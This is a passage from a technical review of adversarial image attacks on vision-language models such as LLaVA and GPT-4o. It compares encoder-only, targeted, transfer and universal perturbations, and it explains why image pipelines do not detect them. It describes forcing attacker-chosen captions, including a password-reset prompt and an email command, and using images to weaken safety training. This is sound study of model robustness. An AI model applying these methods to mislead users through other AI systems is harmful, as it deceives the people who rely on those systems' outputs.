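Measurements support this expectation for LLaVA. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared the visual tokens of clean and perturbed images after the connector. With the original CLIP encoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. Adding random noise to the perturbed images raised the similarity to 0.71 and considerably improved the model's answers. This is some evidence that the displacement causes the errors.

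### Displacement and error

The proposition gives a lower bound on the displacement but not on the error in the answer. A large displacement may cause little error if it affects visual tokens that the language model barely uses, such as the uninformative ones that Fan and colleagues removed without lowering the average score.

*VEAttack* shows that the size of a shift in the vectors is only loosely related to the damage it does. Mei and colleagues ran their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with different measures of distance as the loss. When they maximised Euclidean distance, the measure used in the proposition, the model still scored 39.6 CIDEr on COCO at a budget of 4/255. When they minimised cosine similarity, it scored 7.1. They suggest that Euclidean distance can grow through a few entries that the connector hardly responds to, while lowering cosine similarity requires changing the vector's overall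 direction. The search may also have worked less well with the Euclidean loss. Either way, the proposition establishes only that a shift in the patch tokens can get through, so experiments are needed to determine its effect on the text.

### Patch tokens and the class token

Some earlier attacks on CLIP encoders targeted the class token, which makes sense for a classifier that computes its label from that vector. LLaVA and similar models instead pass the patch tokens to the language model, so a perturbation aimed at the class token can affect the answer only through its side effects on the patch tokens.

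The second proposition in *VEAttack* estimates the size of these side effects. For $n$ patches and a small correction $\epsilon_V$,

$$\frac{\|\Delta z_v\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{\text{cls}}\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{3+\epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 256 patches, the limit is about 3/16, or 0.19, so the patch tokens together would move less than a fifth as far as the class token.

The proof uses a simplified attention layer in which every token gives nearly equal weight, about $1/n$, to every other. It traces a shift of size 1 in the class token back to the layer's input and then forward again. On the way back, most of the shift falls on the class token's input and about $1/n$ falls on each patch. On the way forward, each patch token receives about $1/n$ from the class token, $1/n$ from all the patches together, and $1/n$ from its own shifted input. Each patch token therefore moves by about $3/n$, and the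 combined shift over $n$ patches has size $\sqrt{n}\times 3/n=3/\sqrt{n}$.

The assumption of nearly equal attention weights is doubtful. The 2026 follow-up *PA-Attack* by Mei, Wang and colleagues reports that some patch tokens matter much more than others. A vision-language model kept much of its performance when the researchers masked half of its patch tokens, and it kept more when they retained those that received the most attention from the class token. If attention were uniform, the researchers couldn't use it to identify the important patches.

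The bound's constant of 3 also assumes that the layer's value matrix doesn't lengthen vectors, but Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23 for that matrix in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder. With that norm, their formula raises the constant to about 4 and the limit to 0.25, even if attention is uniform. If some attention weights are more than about 2.5 times the uniform share, the limit exceeds 1, and the proof no longer shows that the patch tokens move less than the class token.

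A further assumption is that the two attacks move the vectors equally far. A real attacker is instead limited in how much they can change the pixels, and a pixel change of a given size might move the class token much further than it would move the patch tokens, or the reverse.

The experiments make a better case than the proof. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255 with three different targets:

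| Vectors the attack tried to move | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | POPE (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

VQAv2 is the successor to the original VQA benchmark. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture, and its F1 score falls when the model misses objects or invents them. Attacking only the patch tokens did the most damage on all three tests. Including the class token weakened the attack, probably because the search had to split a fixed budget between two targets. An attacker doesn't face this choice with an encoder that has no class token, such as Muse Glimmer's.

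### How far the scores fall

The standard figures for an undefended model come from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The attack was white-box, with gradients computed through the encoder, the connector and the language model, and it used the correct captions or answers as labels. It first ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and repeated this with several reference answers. It dropped images whose score had already fallen below a threshold and continued on the others at higher numerical precision. The researchers tested 500 randomly chosen images per task.

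The table compares their results with VEAttack's on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original CLIP encoder. Flickr30k is another set of captioned photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about writing in pictures.

| Task | Clean | White-box, 2/255 | White-box, 4/255 | Encoder-only, 2/255 | Encoder-only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
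| TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

A CIDEr score of 3.1 means that the captions have practically no connection with the images. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, shuffled 1,000 human captions among their images and got an average score of 3.0. The sentences can remain fluent. With perturbations of only 1/255, a model in their tests described a kitten instead of a group of elephants in a line, and a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket instead of horses grazing in a field. At 4/255, some captions broke down into repetition.

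Scores other than CIDEr show the same pattern. Under VEAttack, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 87% of its score on SPICE, which compares the meaning of captions, but only 46% on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in word sequences. Captions tend to use stock phrasing, so a wrong caption can still share much of its wording with a right one.

An accuracy of 0.0 on VQAv2 is worse than guessing. An attacker who knows the right answer can push the model towards "no" whenever the answer is "yes". VEAttack doesn't use the question or the answer, so the model can still get some answers right by guessing, which probably explains part of the gap between 38.4% and zero.

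Mei and colleagues offer another explanation, based on attention. Image tokens received an average attention score of 0.10 from the generated words in captioning, compared with 0.08 in question answering, where the model gave more attention to the user's instructions. This difference is small, and it doesn't explain why performance fell much more on TextVQA than on VQAv2, since both are question-answering tasks. Answers to questions about writing in a picture are hard to guess, so the guessing explanation fits both results better.

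This difference between tasks also matters for the headline figures in *VEAttack*, which are losses of 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on question answering. Both are averages over three models (OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA 1.5) at 4/255, but the first covers only COCO and the second only TextVQA. On VQAv2 the average loss was 45.2%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA fared no better than the smaller one, and its CIDEr score on COCO fell from 119.2 to 6.5. The score of OpenFlamingo, which brings in the image through cross-attention, fell from 79.7 to 3.7.

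Encoder-only attacks can do more damage to question answering than these results suggest. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier attack in *Break the Visual Perception* that moves the patch tokens, breaks up groups of similar ones and separates the class token from the image's caption. When Mei and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, ten times as many as they used for their own VEAttack, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 21.4%. The earlier attack did less damage to captioning than VEAttack.

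### One image, many questions

A white-box attack on one task harms the model less on other tasks with the same image. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a single-label APGD attack at 4/255, then tested them on a different task. Perturbations computed against captions reduced the COCO score to 13.1 but left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9%. Those computed against VQAv2 reduced its accuracy to 25.3% but left the caption score at 58.5. A single set of VEAttack images reduced the caption score to 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4%, more damage on each task than the white-box attack computed against the other task.

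A white-box search can exploit how the language model responds to one particular prompt, so the perturbation it finds may lose its effect when the prompt changes. The encoder in these models produces the same patch tokens whatever the user asks, so shifting those tokens affects every question. Wang and colleagues had already found that perturbations computed on the encoder misled models under different prompts.

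Targeting the language model as well as the encoder adds little when the attacker doesn't use labels. Mei and colleagues extended VEAttack to also push the language model's internal vectors away from their original values. At 4/255, LLaVA's score on Flickr30k fell from 6.3 with the original attack to 5.4 with the extended one. There was no real difference on COCO, and the extended attack took nearly four times as long. Most of the damage from this kind of attack therefore seems to come from the encoder.

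### Measurements from 2026

Malik and colleagues retested LLaVA-1.5-7B in June 2026, this time with the CLIP encoder that takes 336 × 336 pixel images. A single-label APGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255 reduced the model's COCO score from 121.3 to 12.9 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 75.5% to 28.4%. Doubling the limit to 8/255 lowered the accuracy only slightly further, to 26.3%. A stronger attack that used several labels reduced it to zero at the same limit, so the single-label results alone would have overstated the model's resistance.

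Much of the evidence concerns OpenFlamingo or LLaVA 1.5, which dates from 2023. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta tested four later open models. Their attack moved the vectors of each model's vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the model's parameters. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and asked each model for a one-sentence description. An untargeted attack succeeded if a small language model judged that the new description differed in meaning from the original. A targeted attack tried to match the encoder's vectors for another picture, chosen at random, and succeeded if the description fitted that picture.

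| Model | Untargeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

These budgets are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.05 is nearly 13 of the 255 steps and 0.20 is 51. Even the smallest budget, 0.05, is more than three times the 4/255 used in the LLaVA experiments. Zini and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, but the viewing tests described earlier make this doubtful at 0.05 and implausible at 0.20. Untargeted success had already levelled off at 0.05, so it might also be high at 4/255, but they report no results for budgets that small.

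The automatic judge could have inflated the untargeted rates somewhat, though hardly enough to account for rates above 90%. Two accurate descriptions of one picture can emphasise different things, such as the dog or the beach, and a strict judge might count them as different in meaning. The study shows that the weakness isn't limited to LLaVA's CLIP encoder, but all four models are older than Muse Glimmer and the other 2026 models described earlier, so it doesn't measure the weakness in today's leading open models.

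### Captions the attacker chooses

An attacker who can choose a caption's words can do more harm than one who can only make it wrong, because they can use the model to deceive the person reading it. Schlarmann and Hein demonstrated this in 2023 on OpenFlamingo-9B. In their scenario, an honest user finds an image online that a third party has perturbed. Their targeted attack was white-box and used a loss of the same form as the one that trains LLaVA's connector on captions, but it kept the weights fixed and changed the pixels to make the attacker's caption more probable.

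Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the model's output contained the exact target. With 500 attack steps, the target "Please reset your password" succeeded on 51.7% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. A longer sentence about side effects after a vaccination succeeded on 4.0% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example images before the image in question. With four such examples, the password target succeeded on 53.2% of images at 1/255 if the attacker could change only the last image, and on 86.0% if the attacker could change the examples too.

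The length of the search made a large difference. On 100 COCO images at 1/255, the results were:

| APGD steps | Untargeted attack: remaining CIDEr | Targeted attack: success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Ten steps were enough to ruin many captions, but none of the targeted attacks had succeeded by then.

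In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000-step attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, trying six targets on 25 images each. The targets included a web link, advice to sell shares and text formatted as a command to send an email. With the original CLIP encoder, all 150 attempts produced the exact target at both 2/255 and 4/255. Malik and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with three target captions and found success rates close to 100% at 4/255 and 8/255. The samples are small because each attack takes so long, but the results leave little doubt that a white-box attacker can dictate LLaVA's captions. Researchers have also used perturbed images to weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

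The targeted results of Zini and colleagues look low compared with these figures, even though their budgets were larger and their judge accepted any description with the right meaning. One reason is that their search had the harder aim of reproducing the encoder's vectors for a different picture. A white-box search can use any vectors that make the target words probable, even ones no real picture would produce. There may be many such vectors, because visual tokens don't have to come from a fixed list.

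Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks because the success rate stayed near 2%. But the same model's descriptions changed in 93% of untargeted attacks, so its encoder is easy to disturb. Quadrupling the perturbation budget didn't improve targeted success, which may mean that the search didn't make use of the larger budget. The search was also short, at 50 steps. Schlarmann and Hein's attack had reached only 12% of its targets by 100 steps, although with a much smaller budget. A longer search, or one through the whole model, would better test whether Phi-3.5-Vision resists targeted attacks.

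## Do perturbations made on one encoder work on other models?

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a product uses can compute a perturbation on a public encoder, called the surrogate, and use the perturbed image against the product. The attack works only if the perturbation transfers to the product's encoder. Transfer depends mainly on how closely the two encoders are related and how much the attacker may change each pixel.

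### Why transfer might work, and why it might fail

The simplest reason to expect perturbations to transfer is that different models can use the same encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both contain a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation computed on CLIP may pass through the same weights in either model. Jain and colleagues point out that a multimodal model inherits the weaknesses of whatever pretrained encoder its developers build in.

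Encoders that developers trained separately may also share weaknesses. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks learn faint patterns because these predict the class, then networks trained on similar pictures should learn many of the same patterns. The weighted sum from earlier shows what partial overlap would do. Suppose one encoder computes an output with weights $w_i$ and another with weights $w'_i$, that both sets follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that their correlation is $\rho$. The worst perturbation for the first encoder then changes the second encoder's output by about

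$$\varepsilon\sum_i w'_i\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\ \approx\ \rho\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w'_i| .$$

The sum on the right is the most that any perturbation could do to the second encoder, so the transferred effect is a fraction $\rho$ of the maximum. With a correlation of 0.25, an attacker needs a budget of 16/255 to do what 4/255 would do with access to the second encoder. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the perturbation moves the output for a 448 × 448 image about 31 times as far as random noise of the same size. Real encoders aren't linear, but the example shows how a perturbation can transfer and still need a larger budget.

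Transfer might also fail for several reasons. Models take images at different resolutions, and resizing can blur a perturbation and shift it relative to the patch boundaries. Further training changes an encoder's weights. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) separates two conditions for transfer. The perturbation has to move the second encoder's vectors, and that movement has to pass through the connector and language model and change the answer.

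### The same encoder in different models

The strongest results at 2/255 and 4/255 come from models that share an encoder. VEAttack uses only CLIP's weights, so the same perturbed images can be used against every model that contains that version of CLIP. Even at 2/255, it reduced the COCO caption scores of both LLaVA models and OpenFlamingo-9B to about 11 or less, so differences in the language model and in how the image is fed into it offered little protection.

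Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier studies of encoder-based attacks assumed the target model used the same encoder the perturbation was made on, or a very similar one. High transfer rates in those studies show that a perturbation still works when the language model changes, but they are weak evidence that it works when the encoder changes.

### Related encoders

Small differences between encoders can affect whether an attack works on another model. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 as their surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and had a language model judge whether each new caption counted as a successful attack. The strongest earlier attack, by Wang and colleagues, succeeded on 99.8% of images with OpenFlamingo but only 46.0% with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

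OpenFlamingo and LLaVA 1.5 both use a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, but the standard LLaVA 1.5 has the version for 336 × 336 pixel images, which OpenAI trained further at that resolution. This probably explains much of the gap. When Mei and colleagues attacked a LLaVA whose encoder matched their surrogate, its captions failed almost completely at half the budget. OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model. In a separate test on small pictures from ten classes, it misclassified 54% of the clean images, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA.

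Perturbations transfer less well between related encoders when one of them has been adversarially trained. *Robust CLIP* introduced FARE, a copy of CLIP that was then adversarially trained. Mei and colleagues computed adversarial images on the original CLIP, with a perturbation size of 8/255, and tested them on a LLaVA model that used FARE as its vision encoder. The images lowered the model's caption score only from 102.4 to 100.4.

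### Unrelated encoders

Zhang and colleagues also tested models with quite different encoders. Their own attack concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that a caption mentions. The table gives success rates on 1,000 captioned Flickr30k photographs, with all perturbations made on the single CLIP surrogate. The last column gives the similarity between caption and image, measured with several CLIP models, before and after Zhang's attack.

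| Model | Wang's attack | Zhang's attack | Caption similarity, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.319 → 0.190 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 55.4% | 0.315 → 0.297 |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% | 0.333 → 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% | 0.329 → 0.317 |
| BLIP-2 | 27.6% | 38.6% | 0.314 → 0.297 |
| Kimi-VL | 28.2% | 33.2% | 0.316 → 0.304 |

The success rates make the damage look larger than it is. OpenFlamingo's captions lost 0.129 in similarity when nearly every attack succeeded, so that is roughly the drop for a caption unrelated to the picture. If 39% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions had gone that far wrong, the average similarity would have dropped by about 0.05, but it dropped by only 0.012. Most of the successful attacks must therefore have caused partial errors, in which the caption got some important detail wrong but still largely described the image.

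Larger budgets don't guarantee transfer either. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations at 16/255 on the encoders of two other models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. The attacked models' caption scores fell to 9.1 and 19.3, but scores on other models stayed close to those on clean images. Perturbations computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder left Qwen-VL at 131.8 and LLaVA at 114.5, and those computed on Qwen-VL's encoder left mPLUG-Owl2 at 128.3 and LLaVA at 119.4. Wang's attack also failed to transfer.

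Mei and colleagues suggest that encoders in large models become too specialised to share weaknesses. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of patch tokens from three encoders, in which each encoder's tokens formed a separate cluster. This is weak evidence, because separately trained encoders have no common coordinates and would form separate clusters even if they responded to the same patterns. Transfer also failed in the opposite direction. Images perturbed on CLIP at 16/255 lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 131.2. The mismatch between encoders seems to matter more than the size of the surrogate. Sharing a training method isn't enough to remove this mismatch, since Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger CLIP-type model.

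### Image regions tied to the caption

Zhang and colleagues examined whether perturbations transfer poorly because models rely on different regions of the image. They selected the 20% of patches most important to each model, then divided the number of patches selected for both models in a pair by the number selected for either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA and the CLIP surrogate scored 0.112, so their selections overlapped no more than expected by chance. The overlap between SigLIP and CLIP was slightly higher, at 0.156.

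A map that takes the caption into account overlapped more with LLaVA, at 0.223. Grad-ECLIP produced this map by finding the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between an image and a text. Masking these patches removed many more of the important words from the model's caption than masking the same number at random. Wang's attack had changed only 41% of the most relevant patches, and the strength of its perturbation was almost unrelated to their relevance.

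These findings support the claim that caption-related regions are a steadier target, but more strongly for some models than others. With SigLIP, the caption-based map scored 0.164, almost the same as the plain CLIP map. The caption-based map also comes from CLIP, so it isn't independent of the surrogate.

The way Zhang's attack spends its budget complicates the comparison with earlier attacks. Its figure of 8/255 is an average over the image. If $M(i,j)$ is the relevance of a pixel on an image with sides of $R$ pixels, the limit at that pixel is

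$$\varepsilon(i,j)=r\,\varepsilon+\frac{M(i,j)}{\sum_{x,y}M(x,y)}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon R^2,\qquad r=0.2 .$$

Suppose relevance is spread evenly over a quarter of the picture and is zero elsewhere. The background can then change by at most 1.6/255, but the relevant region can change by up to (1.6 + 4 × 6.4)/255 = 27.2/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. Part of the 5 to 11 percentage point improvement on the unmatched models may therefore come from stronger local changes rather than a better choice of target.

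*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) explains weak transfer differently, arguing that earlier attacks used only the surrogate's final layer and so produced perturbations that fit that one encoder too closely. Both explanations may be right, since the final layer also determines which regions a surrogate emphasises.

### Robust encoders as surrogates

Encoders trained to resist perturbations are better surrogates than ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues compared adversarial images computed on the original CLIP with images computed on FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. They tested models with CLIP encoders at 8/255 and the other three models at 16/255. The table gives COCO caption scores, where lower numbers mean more damage.

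| Images computed on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

The increase from 88.3 to 92.2 is probably a sampling effect, because the clean scores cover the full dataset and the attacked scores cover only 500 images. The differences on the right are too large to be explained by sampling. Images perturbed using FARE reduced MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, compared with 43% for images perturbed using CLIP. For Qwen-VL, the reductions were 27% and 5%, although the resulting score of 101 with FARE still indicates fairly good captions.

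A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The task was to retrieve the right caption for an image, and an attack succeeded if that caption was no longer the first result. Replacing CLIP with FARE as the surrogate raised the success rate from 16.6% to 35.4% on ALBEF, an older vision-language model, and from 44.1% to 55.2% on a convolutional version of CLIP.

Mei and colleagues explain the effect by noting that faint, noise-like patterns don't affect FARE, so a search run on it can succeed only by disturbing more meaningful features, which other encoders also use. A search run on an ordinary encoder can stop at patterns that matter only to that encoder. To support this, they tracked how far patch tokens moved during the search. CLIP's tokens moved a long way when the search ran on FARE, while FARE's hardly moved when it ran on CLIP.

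The explanation is plausible and fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that images contain both robust and non-robust features, but the measurements do not establish it. Images perturbed against FARE moved CLIP's tokens further than images perturbed against CLIP did, yet LLaVA's caption score was 38.7 on the FARE images and 3.7 on the CLIP images. The size of the movement is therefore a poor guide to the damage. FARE is also derived from CLIP, so a perturbation strong enough to disturb FARE might be expected to disturb CLIP, which is less resistant, even if it does not disturb other encoders.

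The explanation also seems to predict that a more robust surrogate will transfer better. FARE withstood attacks on itself better than TeCoA did (48.6 versus 25.3). Adversarial images made on FARE did more damage to the three unrelated models, though only slightly more to Qwen-VL, while those made on TeCoA did more damage to all the CLIP-based models. Robustness clearly helps, but something else about the surrogate also matters. In practice, a developer who publishes a robust encoder protects models that use it but also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking models that don't.

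### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The search for it maximises the average loss over many images $x$ with correct outputs $y_x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L(F(x+\delta),\,y_x)\,\big].$$

The pattern can't depend on the details of any one image, so it usually needs a larger perturbation budget. But applying it to a new image takes no further optimization.

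*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that take several images at once. In its scenario, someone posts perturbed pictures or advertisements online without knowing which other pictures a model will receive with them. The researchers learned two patterns, with a budget of 12/255, using 17,000 examples and a model called Mantis-CLIP. They used the whole model, including the language model's attention, so the attack does not rely on the encoder alone.

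Part of the objective rewards perturbations that make the clean images' tokens attend to those of the perturbed images, which spreads the error to images the attacker hasn't touched. Perturbing the first two images worked slightly better than perturbing the last two, as one would expect when the language model's tokens can attend only to earlier tokens.

Without adjustment, the patterns succeeded on 72% to 80% of questions with six other models, averaged over five benchmarks. The strongest earlier attacks reached 49% to 64% on the same models. Success rates ranged by task from 60% on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, to 86% on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

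These figures may overstate the attack's success, because Ishmam and colleagues count incorrect answers as successes and models also make mistakes on clean images. One of the weaker attacks in their comparison roughly indicates the size of this effect. It scored 15.6% with the model VILA-1.5 on one benchmark, where LAMP scored 71.3%, so ordinary mistakes can hardly explain most of LAMP's result. LAMP also succeeded at least as often on all six unseen models as on Mantis-CLIP, where its success rate was 71.9%. This is strange because transfer normally reduces an attack's effect, so an independent replication would be useful.

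The weaker attack comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2025 paper reports failures to find images that defeat the safety training of one vision-language model and also work on others. In Ishmam's test, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% on Mantis-CLIP to 15.6% on VILA-1.5 and 13.6% on MiniGPT-4. A pattern learned on one model may therefore not work on another, and the objective used to learn it makes a large difference.

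### Closed commercial models

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their encoders, so attackers can't choose a matching surrogate. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that earlier targeted attacks often failed on these models. The failed perturbations resembled uniform noise with no recognisable content, and the models either ignored or misread them. The paper's attack, M-Attack, concentrates detail from the target picture in important regions. It reached success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

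M-Attack's perturbations are much larger than those in the LLaVA experiments. Mei and colleagues measured the overall distance between the clean and perturbed versions of 500 images. It averaged 15.3 for M-Attack and 4.4 for VEAttack. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 15.3 means that a typical pixel value changed by about 10/255, so the limit must have been higher. One image had visible word-shaped marks in the sky. The 2025 result is therefore strong evidence that perturbations can transfer to commercial models, but not that perturbations of 2/255 or 4/255 can.

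*ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on robots that use vision-language models, reports more modest results at 16/255. It computed perturbations on three CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder together, then tested 100 COCO images on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The success rates of its two methods were roughly 20% and 30% lower than with a known encoder. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) used images computed on the open model Florence-2 to make GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, mistake cats for dogs, but only in a small preliminary test.

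Using several surrogates at once helps because it favours patterns that they share. In the linear example, a correlation of 0.25 between any two encoders rises to about 0.35 between the average of three surrogates and the hidden encoder. Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders for their main commercial tests and varied the images during the search. They made the same additions to the earlier attacks, with these success rates for untargeted attacks on captions:

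| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| Zhang's | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, was no more resistant than GPT-4o. The errors were also more serious than those of the open models with unmatched encoders. Under Zhang's attack, GPT-4o's captions had an average similarity to the image of 0.257, while the open models' stayed around 0.30 or above. The perturbation budget was again an average of 8/255, with much larger changes allowed in the relevant regions.

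Attacks with a single surrogate did less well. GPT-4o misclassified 2.2% of clean images in a test on small pictures from ten classes, and six earlier attacks raised this to between 9.6% and 27.4%. In another test, on 100 chest X-rays, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong one of four diagnoses in 61% of cases under Zhang's attack. That figure counts every misdiagnosis, and a general-purpose model may well misread some of these X-rays without an attack.

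Two papers from October 2026 describe targeted attacks on commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their method consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. The attack moves the perturbed image's vectors closer to those of a target picture on several surrogates at once. It compares groups of patch tokens as well as the summary of the whole image, in line with the earlier finding that patch tokens matter more than the class token. It aims to make the model produce a description related to the target picture, which is easier than producing the word-for-word captions that white-box attackers obtained from LLaVA.

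*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings, and a panda as a dog. These examples show that an attack can still work after whatever processing a commercial service applies to an uploaded image, but not how often it does.

Small perturbation budgets remain the main obstacle for attackers without the right encoder. Mei and colleagues tested an earlier version of Jia's attack, called FOA-Attack, at 4/255 and found that it did little damage. In another comparison, its perturbation left recognisable outlines of fruit from the target picture on a photograph of a green leaf. A viewer could notice these outlines, but that safeguard is missing when a system processes images without anyone looking at them.

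## Why does nothing check the image, and can a check be added?

A vision-language model accepts a perturbed image, like any other, because the image is a valid file of an acceptable size and every later step is a calculation that works on any numbers of the right shape. No step can reject an image for looking unnatural or a vector for being implausible. Developers can add such a check, but its value depends on how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

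### What each step tests

The decoder, the program that turns an image file into pixel values, checks that the file follows its format, including that the data is complete and matches the stated dimensions. Many services also limit the file's size. Some formats, such as PNG, include checksums, which are numbers calculated from the file's contents to reveal accidental damage. They don't reveal an attack because the attacker changes the pixels before saving the file, and the saving software calculates the checksums from the changed pixels.

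Decoding an 8-bit image always gives whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adversarial searches keep every value inside this range, so a range check would not detect the perturbation. Resizing and normalisation then apply the same arithmetic to every image. Resizing can weaken a perturbation by blurring it, but an attacker who knows the model's input size can supply an image that doesn't need resizing.

The encoder requires only an array of the right shape. Its first matrix turns any patch into a vector, whether the patch shows a dog's ear or television static, and the attention layers assign weights even if none of the patches makes sense. In Muse Glimmer, a 448 × 448 square of pure noise produces 1,024 patch tokens, the same number as a photograph of that size.

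Muse Glimmer's connector ends with a normalisation that gives every visual token a length of about 82 but does not change its direction. This even removes a possible warning sign, because an unusually long or short vector no longer stands out. In two dimensions, the same operation turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (4, −3) into (1.13, −0.85). Both results have the same length and are still at right angles. If one direction meant "dog" and the other "bus", either would pass through normalisation with its direction unchanged.

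The language model processes whatever vectors it receives. A check on them would need a way to tell which are plausible, and closeness to a word is a poor test. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary visual tokens have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with their nearest words, so a rule that rejected distant vectors would reject nearly every photograph. Comparing the vectors with words in context would work better, but LatentLens still found no related word for about a third of visual tokens.

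Even a good test of whether an image's vectors are plausible would miss some attacks. A targeted attack can move the vectors close to those of another real picture, so they are plausible but represent the wrong image. Detecting the mismatch would require a second way to interpret the pixels, and a second encoder might have the same weakness.

### What the text tokenizer does differently

The text tokenizer doesn't check meaning either. It converts both "bus the purple of" and "a purple bus" into valid tokens, and it doesn't screen for lies or malicious requests. Attackers have exploited this by adding strings of text that weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

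The tokenizer limits text to the rows of the vocabulary table. A user cannot type a vector one hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat", but pixel values can change in steps of about that size.

A count shows how different the two kinds of input are. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 602,112 pixel values in a 448 × 448 image can stay the same or move up or down by as many as four steps, which gives nine choices. The number of images within the budget is therefore up to

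$$9^{602{,}112}\approx 10^{574{,}561}.$$

The exact number is smaller for images with very dark or very bright areas, where some values can change less. Muse Glimmer turns an image of this size into 256 visual tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows $100{,}000^{256}=10^{1{,}280}$ texts of 256 tokens. That total includes all the nonsense texts, whereas the first number counts only images that look almost the same as one photograph. If each of the 256 tokens had five acceptable synonyms, a given text would have about $10^{199}$ close variants.

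These numbers do not prove that images are more dangerous than text. A program that always output "dog" would be completely stable, however many neighbours its input had. Most neighbours of a photograph are harmless, since random noise of the same size does little damage. Resolution greatly changes the count but has no comparable effect on robustness. A 224 × 224 image has only about $10^{143{,}640}$ neighbours at 4/255, yet white-box attacks on images of that size reduced LLaVA's captioning score almost to zero.

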